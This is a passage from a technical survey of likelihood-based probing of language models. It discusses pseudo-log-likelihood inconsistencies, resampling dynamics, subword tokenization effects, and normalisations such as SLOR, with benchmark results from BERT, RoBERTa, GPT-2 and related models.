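The two routes thus typically disagree by a factor of about two. If one route makes the new text ten times as probable as the original, the other might make it five or twenty times as probable. The factor is a geometric average, and Sana and colleagues found a broad spread around it in BERT. GPT-2's disagreement is zero by construction, because they computed each side from its log-likelihoods for whole texts.

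Young and colleagues had already run an equivalent check on 7,431 sets of four adjacent word pairs from web text. They calculated one of the eight probabilities in each set from the other seven, then compared the result with the model's figure. The mean discrepancy was 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. In some cases the calculated value was greater than one, so it could not be a probability.

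Imperfect learning is a more likely cause of incompatibility than pseudo-log-likelihood training itself, because the theorems about ideal training show that the training objective is optimized when the predictions are compatible. Sana and colleagues instead call incompatibility a structural consequence of that training. Larger models still have the problem, though. The larger BERT is less consistent than the smaller one, and the two studies disagree about which RoBERTa is worse.

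Autoregressive models are immune only when the researcher scores text from left to right. Wagner and colleagues hid two adjacent words and calculated their joint probability in both orders, revealing the first word before predicting the second and then the reverse. They tested seven masked models and eleven others that generate text autoregressively, which they prompted to fill in the blanks. The differences between the two orders were statistically significant in 16 of the 18 models on recent news and in all 18 on Wikipedia text. The masked models' median differences were close to zero, although individual differences varied widely, while the prompted models' medians were further from zero. Some of the prompted models' inconsistency may come from misunderstanding the task. (Diffusion models can have the same problem: *Tractable Transformers for Flexible Conditional Generation* (2025) reports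 that one called SEDD gives "The cat is cute" different log-likelihoods in forward and reverse order.)

### Resampling words for thousands of steps

A masked model's predictions can also define a distribution indirectly, through a process that starts with any text. Each step hides a random token and draws a replacement from the model's prediction. Physicists call this Glauber dynamics. If every token always has some chance of appearing, the process has exactly one long-run distribution, whatever the starting text. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that choosing the position at random matters, because visiting positions in a fixed order can lead to a different long-run distribution for each order.

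If a masked model's predictions are compatible with a single joint distribution, repeatedly resampling words would, in the long run, produce texts according to that distribution. For example, if the model gave "she" twice the probability of "he" in some blank, resampling would produce the "she" version of that text twice as often as the "he" version. This isn't guaranteed when the predictions are incompatible, so the bias a researcher measures in one blank may differ from the bias in text the model generates by repeated resampling.

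Sana and colleagues ran this process on BERT-base for 10,000 steps per run. The text usually lost its original subject and then wandered, sometimes getting stuck. In 30 runs they found 17 traps, in which the text barely changed for 150 to 4,950 steps. The longest-lasting trap was a string of 15 full stops. Each full stop had a probability of at least 0.997 given the others, so the string's PLL is above −0.05, which is almost the maximum possible and far higher than RoBERTa's −1.006 for "San Francisco". Another trap contained the absurd claim that in England "ornamental guacamole was made by filling wooden sauce jars with vegetables". Its words were probable enough given one another that the process rarely changed them.

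As a case study, Sana and colleagues tracked political content in 50 runs, ten each starting from texts about health, sport, science, food and technology. Every 200 steps, a classifier assigned scores to nine topic labels that summed to 1, so an even split would give politics 0.111. The average politics score rose for all five starting subjects, and 46 of the 50 runs exceeded 0.111 at least once, with a peak of 0.979. After 10,000 steps, however, only the runs that started with food averaged above 0.111, because of two of the ten runs. In a smaller comparison, RoBERTa ended above 0.111 for two subjects and ModernBERT for none.

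This is weak evidence of a political leaning. Nine scores that add up to one always include at least one of 0.111 or more, so a text that drifts from subject to subject for 50 readings is likely to reach that score on several topics. Sana and colleagues describe politics as one region the process often visits rather than its destination.

Yamakoshi and colleagues had a more favourable result. They collected 5,000 resampled sentences of 11 tokens from BERT, and the frequency ranking of the words had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text. The process can get trapped by phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", where no single word is likely to change while the other two stay in place, so they restarted it from a fully masked sentence with probability 0.001 on each pass. Without the restarts, one sentence could persist for 5,000 passes. McAllester judges that, for ordinary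 language, the process cannot reach its long-run distribution in any feasible time.

### Constructing a distribution from the predictions

Researchers have also tried to construct a sentence distribution explicitly. The simplest way, which Salazar and colleagues discuss, is to normalise the PLL by the total for all texts of the same length. This works whether or not the model's predictions are compatible with each other, but the resulting distribution does not preserve those predictions.

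*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) proves this with another two-word language. "a a" has a probability of 97%, and "a b", "b a" and "b b" have 1% each. All the masked predictions come from this distribution, so they are compatible. Yet the normalised PLL gives "b b" a probability of about 20%. When the second word is *b*, the first word should be *a* 50% of the time, but under the normalised PLL it is *a* only 2% of the time.

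Goyal and colleagues used Metropolis–Hastings to sample from the normalised PLL without computing the total. The method draws a replacement word from the masked model as before, then compares the PLLs of the old and new sentences and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the long-run frequencies of sentences match the normalised PLL. For German-to-English translation with a masked translation model, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 9.03 under plain resampling to 24.74. Human raters also found its open-ended sentences more coherent.

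Yamakoshi and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two methods on word frequencies. The word frequencies in sentences sampled by PLL had a correlation of only 0.48 with those in the training text. The studies show that one set of masked predictions can yield two quite different distributions. They don't settle which method represents BERT better, because they used different sentence lengths and only Yamakoshi and colleagues used restarts.

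The Hammersley–Clifford–Besag construction preserves the predictions if they are compatible. It starts from a reference text *y*, called the pivot, and turns it into the target text *x* one word at a time, multiplying the probability ratios along the way:

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i+1}, \ldots, y_n)}{P(y_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i+1}, \ldots, y_n)}$$

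The formula follows one route through the kind of rectangle that Sana and colleagues tested. Its result depends on the choice of route and pivot unless the predictions are compatible.

Brooks and colleagues used the construction to fill gaps of two to five tokens, with mask markers as the pivot. On 100,000 examples of English prose, it raised BERT-base's rate of exactly correct answers from 10.63% to 11.43% but lowered RoBERTa's from 25.81% to 25.29%. They also tried every possible pivot in Ithaca, a model of ancient Greek inscriptions whose vocabulary has only 34 symbols. The symbol for a missing character worked about as well as the standard method, while 31 of the others did more than 50% worse.

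The Arnold–Gokhale construction searches for the distribution whose conditional probabilities are, taken together, closest to the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are compatible. The search must store a probability for every combination of the hidden tokens. With BERT's vocabulary, that means hundreds of millions of numbers for two tokens and trillions for three.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim therefore compared the methods on two hidden tokens at a time, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. Even so, each example required more than 28,000 runs of BERT. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally probable ones. The figures below are for BERT-base on short sentences from the SNLI dataset.

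| Method | Assumption about the predictions | Two random positions | Two adjacent positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply BERT's predictions with both tokens hidden | Hidden tokens are independent | 19 | 75 |
| Normalised PLL | None, but it alters them | 22 | 126 |
| Hammersley–Clifford–Besag | Compatible | 23 | 589 |
| Arnold–Gokhale | None | 13 | 22 |

The normalised PLL and Hammersley–Clifford–Besag both do worse here than simply assuming that the hidden words are independent, except that with BERT-large the normalised PLL does better for adjacent words. Arnold–Gokhale is clearly the best. In some cases its distribution predicts a single hidden word better than BERT does, which suggests that training masked models to be compatible might improve them. But it can't be applied to whole sentences, so it can't replace the PLL in a likelihood probe.

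### Does the inconsistency matter for a probe?

The contradictions may be too small to matter. Yamakoshi and colleagues argue that they tend to be negligible in practice, citing studies of dependency networks from 2000 and 2007, long before BERT. Brooks and colleagues call BERT's predictions "compatible enough" to improve gap-filling in some cases. A typical contradiction is a factor of two, which is small compared with the distortion the PLL formula alone can cause.

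In one example, Torroba Hennigen and Kim hide the words "man is" in a sentence that begins "The man is at the casino". After "man", BERT gives "was" about 16 times the probability of "is". It also gives "man" a probability of 0.03 before "was" and 0.00002 before "is", a ratio of 1,500. A PLL multiplies the two predictions for each version, which makes "man was" about 25,000 times as probable as "man is". The factor of 1,500 could arise even if BERT's predictions were compatible.

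Incompatibility also does not affect a probe that compares two words in a single blank, because the probe uses only one prediction, whose probabilities add up to one. It becomes a problem when a probe combines predictions from different blanks or changes more than one word.

This inconsistency especially affects measures of association. A researcher could measure how strongly a model links "nurse" with "she" and "engineer" with "he" in two ways. One is to hide the pronoun and see how much the odds of "she" over "he" rise when "nurse" replaces "engineer". The other is to hide the occupation and see how much the odds of "nurse" over "engineer" rise when "she" replaces "he". In any single distribution, both methods must give the same number, and rearranging the formula for δ shows that their logarithms differ by exactly δ. If these words behaved like the random ones in the rectangle test, the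 two measurements would typically differ by a factor of two. That would hardly matter for an association that multiplies the odds by 50, but one that multiplies them by 1.5 in one direction could come out below 1 in the other. The discrepancy may also be larger than average for such words, since Sana and colleagues found that it grows with the influence two words have on each other, which is what stereotype tests measure.

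Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel over many test items, and the near-zero medians that Wagner and colleagues found in masked models suggest that this often happens. But a test that uses the same few pronouns or group names throughout could repeat the same error in every item. Contradictions can also change a model's answers. Young and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly by filling in blanks, on multiple-choice questions and found that two ways of masking the same question led to different answers 14% of the time on average. As Sana and colleagues acknowledge, no one has yet measured how much incompatibility distorts PLL scores themselves.

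## Words split into several tokens

The PLL has a further fault when a tokenizer splits a word. In "The traveler lost the souvenir", one of Kauf and Ivanova's test sentences, "souvenir" is split into *so*, *##uven* and *##ir*. The standard method masks these pieces one at a time, so BERT predicts *so* with *##uven* and *##ir* visible right after the blank. Hardly anything else fits there, so the prediction is nearly certain, and the same is true of the other two pieces. None of the three predictions depends much on whether travelers tend to lose souvenirs.

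This is an extreme form of the double counting in "San Francisco", because the pieces of a word predict one another better than almost any two words do. Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so it consistently inflates the scores of rare words. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) gives an example from DeBERTa, a later masked model. Its tokenizer splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, and the word scores −2.1, while the common one-token word "super" scores −9.6. The paper puts the difference at seven orders of magnitude, which implies base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms it would be a factor of about 1,800.

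Autoregressive models don't have this fault, because they predict the first piece of a word before they have any information about the rest. Splitting therefore distorts only the masked model's scores when the two kinds of model are compared.

### Three ways to score "souvenir"

Kauf and Ivanova compare the original method with two alternatives that hide more of the word. The within-word left-to-right method hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word. The whole-word method hides every piece of the word for each target piece. All three leave the other words of the sentence visible.

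| Piece scored | Original | Within-word left-to-right | Whole-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *so* | ___ ##uven ##ir | ___ ___ ___ | ___ ___ ___ |
| *##uven* | so ___ ##ir | so ___ ___ | ___ ___ ___ |
| *##ir* | so ##uven ___ | so ##uven ___ | ___ ___ ___ |

Write *C* for the other words in the sentence and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ for the pieces of the word. The word's score under each method is

$$\text{original:} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(w_j \mid C, \text{all other pieces})$$

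$$\text{within-word left-to-right:} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(w_j \mid C, w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1})$$

$$\text{whole-word:} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(w_j \mid C)$$

and the sentence's score is the sum over its words. The figures below are invented, but they could all come from one distribution.

| Probability of | Original | Within-word left-to-right | Whole-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *so* | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
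| *##uven* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| *##ir* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.00018 | 0.0000000006 |
| Score | −0.26 | −8.6 | −21.2 |

Suppose "key", a single token, has a probability of 0.01 in the same place. Its score is −4.6 under all three methods. So the original method makes "souvenir" look far more probable than "key", when it should be about 55 times less probable.

The left-to-right method scores a split word correctly because it applies the chain rule inside the word. The whole-word method scores it too low because it treats the pieces as independent, and *##uven* is very improbable until *so* is in place. Neither alternative changes how the score handles dependencies between words. In RoBERTa, "San" and "Francisco" are one token each, so all three methods give the phrase the same PLL.

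### Tests of the correction

Kauf and Ivanova's main test set has 782 pairs of simple five- to seven-word sentences about plausible and implausible events. They chose it because it contains many split words. BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6% of the words and GPT-2's splits 40.3%. In two larger collections, one of general American English and one of read-aloud books, BERT's tokenizer splits 8% of the words and GPT-2's splits about 25%.

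Longer sentences should have lower scores on average, because each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below one. With the original method, however, BERT gave higher scores to sentences with more tokens. The sentences differed in length by at most two words, so many of the extra tokens must have come from split words. With both alternative methods, sentences with more tokens scored lower, as they did with GPT-2's log-likelihoods. Scores from the left-to-right method also tracked word frequency best of the three.

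The next test compared BERT's scores with GPT-2's on the same sentences. The correlation was very low with the original method and much higher with the alternatives, and left-to-right scored slightly highest. The pattern held for larger models, but was weaker in the two collections with fewer split words. Kauf and Ivanova take this as a sign that the corrected score is valid for comparing models. The result does suggest that splitting had hidden a real agreement between BERT and GPT-2. But a researcher who chooses a scoring method because its scores correlate with GPT-2's can't then use that correlation as evidence that the two models are alike. The length and frequency tests are better reasons for the choice because their expected results don't depend on GPT-2.

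Kauf and Ivanova's BLiMP results also include their left-to-right score for the whole sentence. The figures are the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Original | Within-word left-to-right | Whole-word | Whole sentence left-to-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 79.3 |
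| RoBERTa-large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 80.4 |

The within-word left-to-right method performs best for all four models, though by as little as 0.2 points. RoBERTa-base's gain of 1.3 points is nearly as large as the 1.6-point gap between BERT-base and GPT-2 in Salazar and colleagues' comparison. With this method, RoBERTa-base improved from 81.0% to 84.4% on words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, but BERT-base fell from 71.2% to 69.8% on quantifiers.

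The scoring method matters even for minimal pairs, whose sentences share nearly all their words, because a tokenizer may split only one of the two words that differ. If it kept "annoy" whole and split "annoys", the original method would inflate the score of "The cats annoys Tim", and the whole-word method would penalise that sentence. Such mismatches probably explain why the whole-word method cut BERT-base's accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 92.4% to 88.5%.

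### When extra masks lower scores

Other researchers have had mixed results from hiding more tokens. Samuel tested DeBERTa on ReCoRD, a reading test in which the model picks the name that fills a gap. DeBERTa scored 80.9% using the original method, 78.2% using within-word left-to-right masking and 75.8% using whole-word masking. It scored 87.1% using Samuel's own method, which hides the target token and the next two tokens, whether or not they belong to the same word. DeBERTa's training hid runs of at most three tokens, so a long name may need more adjacent blanks than the model was trained to fill.

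Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, varied the number of adjacent blanks from one to six. In one model, going from one to six lowered accuracy on BLiMP from about 82.6% to 80.2%, but raised it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from about 39% to 45%. They suggest that the science answers contain more rare words, which tokenizers are more likely to split. (They also suggest that a single blank may underestimate split words, which is the opposite of what Kauf and Ivanova found and of Samuel's own example.)

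Samuel and Charpentier scored every task with one blank and with six, and kept the better result. This works only when a test has right answers. A stereotype test has none, so its results can't show which number of blanks is better. *CardioLM* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that would suit such cases. It scores masked models for cardiology in seven languages with both the original method and Kauf and Ivanova's, so readers can at least see whether a conclusion depends on the scoring method.

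*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) kept the original method for a test built around rare words, because hiding more than one token generally gave lower scores. This counts against the correction if "scores" means accuracy, but if it means the PLLs themselves, the correction should lower them. The test design also offers some protection against inflated scores. It swaps the key words of two correct sentences, so that "cat" and "boat", for example, each appear once in a suitable context and once in an unsuitable one. Any inflation that comes from the word itself then affects the correct and incorrect sentences about equally.

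### The fixed number of pieces

Even the left-to-right method reveals how many pieces are missing. It puts three blanks after "The traveler lost the" to score "souvenir", but only one to score "key". These are separate prediction tasks, each with its own probabilities that add up to one, so "souvenir" is weighed only against other ways to fill three blanks, not against "key". If the model's underlying distribution had three pieces in that place only 5% of the time, the score for "souvenir" should be 3.0 lower than the one the method gives. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for a way to normalise scores over words with different numbers of pieces.

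Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, avoids it with a new kind of masked model, SubSegDeBERTa, which hides a whole word behind a single mask marker, however long the word is. The model then gives a probability to every way of dividing the word into pieces, and adds these up:

$$P(w \mid C) = \sum_{T} \prod_{j} P(t_j \mid C, \text{earlier letters of } w)$$

The sum is over the possible divisions *T* of the word, and *t*ⱼ is the *j*th piece of *T*. For "dogs", it includes *dogs*, *dog* + *s* and *do* + *gs*. A PLL built from these word probabilities doesn't depend on a fixed division.

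After training on 100 million words, SubSegDeBERTa scored 78.2% on BLiMP, against 74.0% for a conventional masked model with the same main network. With 10 million words, the advantage was 0.9 points. These gains reflect changes to both the model and the scoring. The method requires training a model from scratch, so it can't correct the scores of BERT or RoBERTa.

Kauf and Ivanova tested only English, and they warn that their results may not carry over to agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts. A typical word in these languages splits into more tokens, and the left-to-right method leaves the model more uncertain about each one. In languages whose words seldom change form, a vocabulary can include most words as single tokens, so the correction matters less.

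### Averages per token, word and byte

Researchers often divide a score by the number of tokens so that they can compare texts of different lengths. For masked models, Salazar and colleagues turned this average into a pseudo-perplexity. For a collection of sentences with *N* tokens in total, it is

$$\mathrm{PPPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{W} \mathrm{PLL}(W)\Big)$$

and lower values are better. But *N* depends on the tokenizer. Suppose that two masked models both give a sentence a PLL of −12, and that one tokenizer divides it into six tokens and the other into eight. The averages are −2 and −1.5, so the pseudo-perplexities are 7.4 and 4.5. The second model looks much better only because its tokenizer cuts the text more finely.

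Salazar and colleagues warned against comparing pseudo-perplexities across vocabularies, and proposed dividing the total log-probability by the number of words instead of tokens. On clear speech recordings, the word-level pseudo-perplexities of their seven masked models ranged from 6.6 to 24.2. When the models were used to choose among transcriptions, those with lower values left the same number of errors or fewer.

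Counting words fixes the denominator but leaves the leak in the numerator. In the collection these recordings come from, RoBERTa's tokenizer splits 24.3% of words and BERT's splits 8%, so the original method inflates RoBERTa's total more. This may explain part of RoBERTa-base's advantage over BERT-base (21.9 against 24.2).

Averaging a word's score over its pieces can undo the correction. *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) describes a system that predicts how difficult English words are for learners. The system computes all three kinds of score for each word and divides each score by the number of pieces. In the invented example, this would raise the left-to-right score of "souvenir" from −8.6 to −2.9, above the −4.6 of "key". The division does little harm in that system, because a trained predictor combines the scores with other inputs, but it would be a serious error in a probe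 that compares the scores directly.

For autoregressive models, the usual remedy is to divide by a quantity that belongs to the text. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) counts characters, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) counts bytes, the units in which computers store text. (An unaccented English letter takes one byte.) For a text of *B* bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

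Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute the common belief that this makes the tokenizer irrelevant. They consider untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size *V* the same probability, so each token takes log₂ *V* bits to encode. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens does best.

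They also prove that no metric can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two but not the third, so a difference between two models may be due to their tokenizers rather than to what they learned. This is a weak objection to using bits per byte in a likelihood probe, which needs the second property because it is meant to measure a model's predictions, wherever they come from.

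A good average also does not imply good choices within pairs. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that another researcher had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on BLiMP's grammatical sentences and accuracy on BLiMP was only 0.02.

Dividing PLLs by the number of bytes would likewise give two masked models a common denominator, but it would not put a masked model and an autoregressive model on the same scale.

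### Names and group terms

Bias tests often depend on personal names and words for social groups, and tokenizers split some of these more often than others. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined 5,748 first names from a US source and confirmed an earlier finding that White male names are more likely to be single tokens. Suppose a probe compares "Nancy is a nurse" with "Nichelle is a nurse", and the tokenizer splits only "Nichelle". The original method inflates the second sentence's score and the whole-word method lowers it, whatever the model has learned about nurses. More test items won't remove the error, because it favours the same group each time. An autoregressive model that had learned the same associations could therefore have a quite different preference rate.

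*Nichelle and Nancy* found that models treated names from different demographic groups differently even when the names had the same number of tokens, so splitting does not account for all differences between names. A researcher could avoid the leak by using only one-token names, but this would exclude more names from some groups than from others and leave only the most common names. The CrowS-Pairs variant of the PLL also avoids the leak, by leaving the words that differ out of the sum.

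*AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses the within-word left-to-right method because models split some of its group names into several tokens. Its 313 sentence pairs, in English and Konkani, are about communities in the Indian state of Goa, such as the Tarvottis (seafarers) and Mundkars (tenants). The average number of tokens per group term in English ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 across the five masked models tested.

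Models that split the English terms more showed less bias, but with five models the correlation of −0.82 is not statistically significant. It could also have a common cause, since a model trained on more Indian text would probably have better vocabulary entries for these groups and more exposure to stereotypes about them. In Konkani the correlation was 0.43, and every model's preference rate was close to 50%.

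No scoring method can correct for a tokenizer that discards part of the name. The tokenizer of IndicBERT-v1, one of the five models, drops vowel signs from Konkani text, so "Nustekar" (fisherman) loses three of its five syllables. Barbosa and colleagues also score the whole sentence, including the group's name, so a sentence can still score higher just because the group is mentioned frequently.

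## Word frequency and sentence length

A rare word lowers a sentence's score even if the tokenizer does not split it. In *How Furiously Can Colorless Green Ideas Sleep?*, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) compare "the cat is big" with "the yak is big". Both are good English, but the second is less probable because people write about yaks less often. Longer sentences also score lower, and the effects of word frequency and length differ in size between log-likelihoods and PLLs.

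### How a rare word enters each score

In either kind of model, a word's log-probability in context has two parts:

$$\log P(w_t \mid \text{context}) = \log P(w_t) + \log \frac{P(w_t \mid \text{context})}{P(w_t)}$$

A word's log-probability in context is the sum of its unigram log-probability and its pointwise mutual information with the context. The first is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency, and the second measures how much the context helps to predict the word. If two models have learned the same word frequencies, their scores for a sentence include the same unigram total and differ only in total pointwise mutual information.

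In "The yak is big", no other word suggests "yak", so both kinds of model give it a low probability. In "The yak carried the Tibetan herder's tent", an autoregressive model predicts "yak" from "The" alone, so the word's probability is still low, but "yak" then makes "Tibetan" more probable. A masked model predicts each of these two words with the other in its context, so the association raises the probability of both and is counted twice, as in "San Francisco".

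### Cost along the sentence

Salazar and colleagues plotted the average surprisal (negative log-probability) of tokens at each position in transcripts of read-aloud books. In GPT-2, surprisal is by far the highest at the first token, then falls along the sentence, quickly at first and more slowly later. In BERT, on 189 transcripts of 19 tokens each, the curve is nearly flat because the model predicts each token from the other 18.

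BERT's curve does spike at the ends. Cased BERT gives the first word a low probability because the transcripts are all in lower case. The last word before the full stop also gets a low probability, because the recordings were cut at pauses, not at the ends of sentences.

If the curve is flat, the total grows in proportion to length, and dividing by the number of tokens is a reasonable correction. If the curve falls, dividing by length overcorrects. Suppose the first five tokens of a text have negative log-probabilities of 9, 6, 5, 5 and 5 in an autoregressive model, an average of 6. Five more tokens at 4 each bring the average down to 5, so the longer text gets a better score just for being longer. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese counterpart of BLiMP, uses this average for autoregressive models because its paired sentences can differ in length.

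A gentler correction comes from machine translation. It divides the score of an *n*-token sentence by

$$\left(\frac{5+n}{5+1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where a smaller exponent α means a weaker correction. Salazar and colleagues used 1.0 for PLLs and the customary 0.6 for the scores of their translation models, which write from left to right. Going from 5 tokens to 20 multiplies the divisor by 2.5 with the first exponent and by 1.7 with the second.

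They speculate that an exponent of 0.6 works because surprisal falls as the sentence goes on. If the surprisal at position *x* is proportional to (5 + *x*)^−0.4, the total grows roughly as (5 + *n*)^0.6. But they measured this curve on GPT-2, and a translation model can use the source sentence to help predict even the first word. The argument explains why one length correction can't serve both kinds of score, but it doesn't establish that 0.6 is the right exponent for GPT-2.

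### SLOR

The best-known correction for both frequency and length is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which dates from 2012. It subtracts the unigram log-probabilities and divides by the number of tokens:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\log P(W) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t)\Big)$$

In an invented example, the words in "The cat is big" have overall frequencies of 0.05, 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.0005, and an autoregressive model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.005 in context. Replacing "cat" with "yak", which is 100 times rarer both overall and after "The", leaves the other words' figures the same.

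| | The cat is big | The yak is big |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −17.5 | −22.1 |
| Unigram log-probability | −24.4 | −29.0 |
| Difference | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| SLOR | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For a masked model, researchers replace the log-likelihood with the PLL. In both cases, the subtraction leaves only the contribution of context, which the two scores count differently. This has a surprising effect on the earlier phrases A (rare words that almost always occur together) and B (common words). The table uses the probabilities of their words as overall frequencies.

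| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −4.61 | −3.91 |
| PLL | −0.11 | −3.22 |
| SLOR from the log-likelihood | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| SLOR from the PLL | 4.50 | 0.69 |

The uncorrected scores rank the phrases in opposite orders, but both versions of SLOR rank A first. For two-word phrases from a single distribution, one version is always exactly twice the other, so they always give the same order. This order reflects how strongly the words in each phrase are associated, not how probable the phrase is, since B is twice as probable as A.

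On longer texts, the two versions of SLOR can again produce different rankings, because a PLL can count a dependence among three tokens three times but one between two tokens only twice. One bit of dependence counted three times adds 3 bits to a PLL, while 1.2 bits counted twice add only 2.4.

SLOR also needs word frequencies from the model's training text, which is often not public. When a tokenizer splits a word, the unigram total treats the pieces as independent, which makes the word seem rarer than it is and raises the sentence's SLOR.

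### Tests against human ratings

Lau and colleagues compared several corrections on both kinds of score. They took 50 sentences from Wikipedia and machine-translated them into four other languages and back, which produced 250 sentences of varying quality. An average of about 16 people rated how natural each sentence sounded. The table shows the correlation between these ratings and the models' scores. XLNet was trained to predict tokens in many different orders, so the same network can score a sentence from left to right or with context on both sides.

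| Model and context | No correction | Divided by length | Exponent of 0.8 | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, left to right | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| XLNet, left to right | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| XLNet, both sides | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| BERT (lower case), both sides | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

XLNet is the most informative case because only the scoring method changes. SLOR raises the correlation by 0.21 for its left-to-right score and by 0.01 for its two-sided score. This fits the idea that context on both sides offsets much of the effect of rare words. The two-sided scores work best with the exponent of 0.8, although BERT's flat curve would suggest plain division by length. But Lau and colleagues tried only one exponent, and people's ratings may also depend on length.

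SLOR improved GPT-2's correlation only a little in this test. Adding the three sentences that came before the test sentence in Wikipedia helped much more, raising the correlation from 0.34 to 0.59 when scores were divided by length. BERT's correlation rose only from 0.63 to 0.68. This difference would be expected if a lack of context most harms an autoregressive model's predictions of the first words. SLOR had also performed poorly in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), although earlier work had found it the best predictor of ratings.

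One reason for the mixed results may be that SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, propose MORCELA, which fits the correction to each model:

$$\mathrm{MORCELA}(W) = \frac{\log P(W) - \beta \sum_t \log P(w_t) + \gamma}{n}$$

SLOR is the special case where β = 1 and γ = 0. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated both parameters from human ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal. They used two families of autoregressive models, Pythia and OPT.

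The best frequency weight β was below 1 for every model and generally fell with model size. It fell from 0.896 to 0.645 between the Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and from 0.743 to 0.611 between the smallest and largest OPT models. Larger models are better at predicting rare words from context (the name of a chemical compound in a scientific article, for example), so their scores need less correction for word frequency. For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.17 over SLOR.

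Freeing the length term γ alone brought most of the gain, whereas freeing β with γ fixed at 0 hardly improved the fit. The best γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones. Dividing by length had therefore overcorrected, as expected from GPT-2's falling curve.

SLOR can thus create an apparent difference between a small and a large model of the same kind. The problem is probably worse when comparing a masked model with an autoregressive one. A masked model uses more context to predict each word, so by the same reasoning its best β should be lower still, but Tjuatja and colleagues didn't test one. Fitting β and γ also requires human ratings, and a correction fitted to ratings of naturalness may not suit a test of stereotypes.

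### One model scored in both directions

Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, applied SLOR to both kinds of model on a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP. They also trained GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks, so one network yields both a log-likelihood and a PLL. The table gives the percentage of 508 test items that each model got right. The GPT-BERT in the table was trained on 10 million words of captions from children's videos, while RoGPT2 and RoBERT are existing Romanian models.

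| Model and score | Sum | Divided by tokens | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, log-likelihood | 67.3 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| GPT-BERT, PLL | 79.1 | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| RoGPT2, log-likelihood | 93.9 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| RoBERT, PLL | 92.5 | 90.7 | 92.3 |

With plain sums of log-probabilities, GPT-BERT's bidirectional mode seems much better at grammar than its left-to-right mode, scoring 11.8 points higher. SLOR cuts the lead to 1.9 points, and nearly all of that change comes from dividing by length. But length also affects PLLs. When GPT-BERT was trained on only 1 million words of captions, SLOR raised the accuracy of both PLLs and left-to-right scores by about 12 points.

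Of the two existing models, RoGPT2 leads by 1.4 points on sums, and RoBERT leads by 1.9 points on SLOR. These gaps are small for 508 items, and RoBERT's SLOR also uses the within-word left-to-right masking of Kauf and Ivanova. Still, reporting only one measure could make either kind of model look better at Romanian grammar, depending on the measure chosen.

### Rare words in minimal pairs

Minimal pairs are meant to make such corrections unnecessary. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested how well this works for rare words by regenerating all of BLiMP at three word-frequency levels. Words at the rarest level occur about 0.016 to 0.16 times per million words of English.

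In seven autoregressive models without instruction tuning, the log-probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer. Accuracy on sentence pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest level. So word frequency has a large effect on the scores of single sentences, but that effect almost disappears when the two sentences in a pair are compared.

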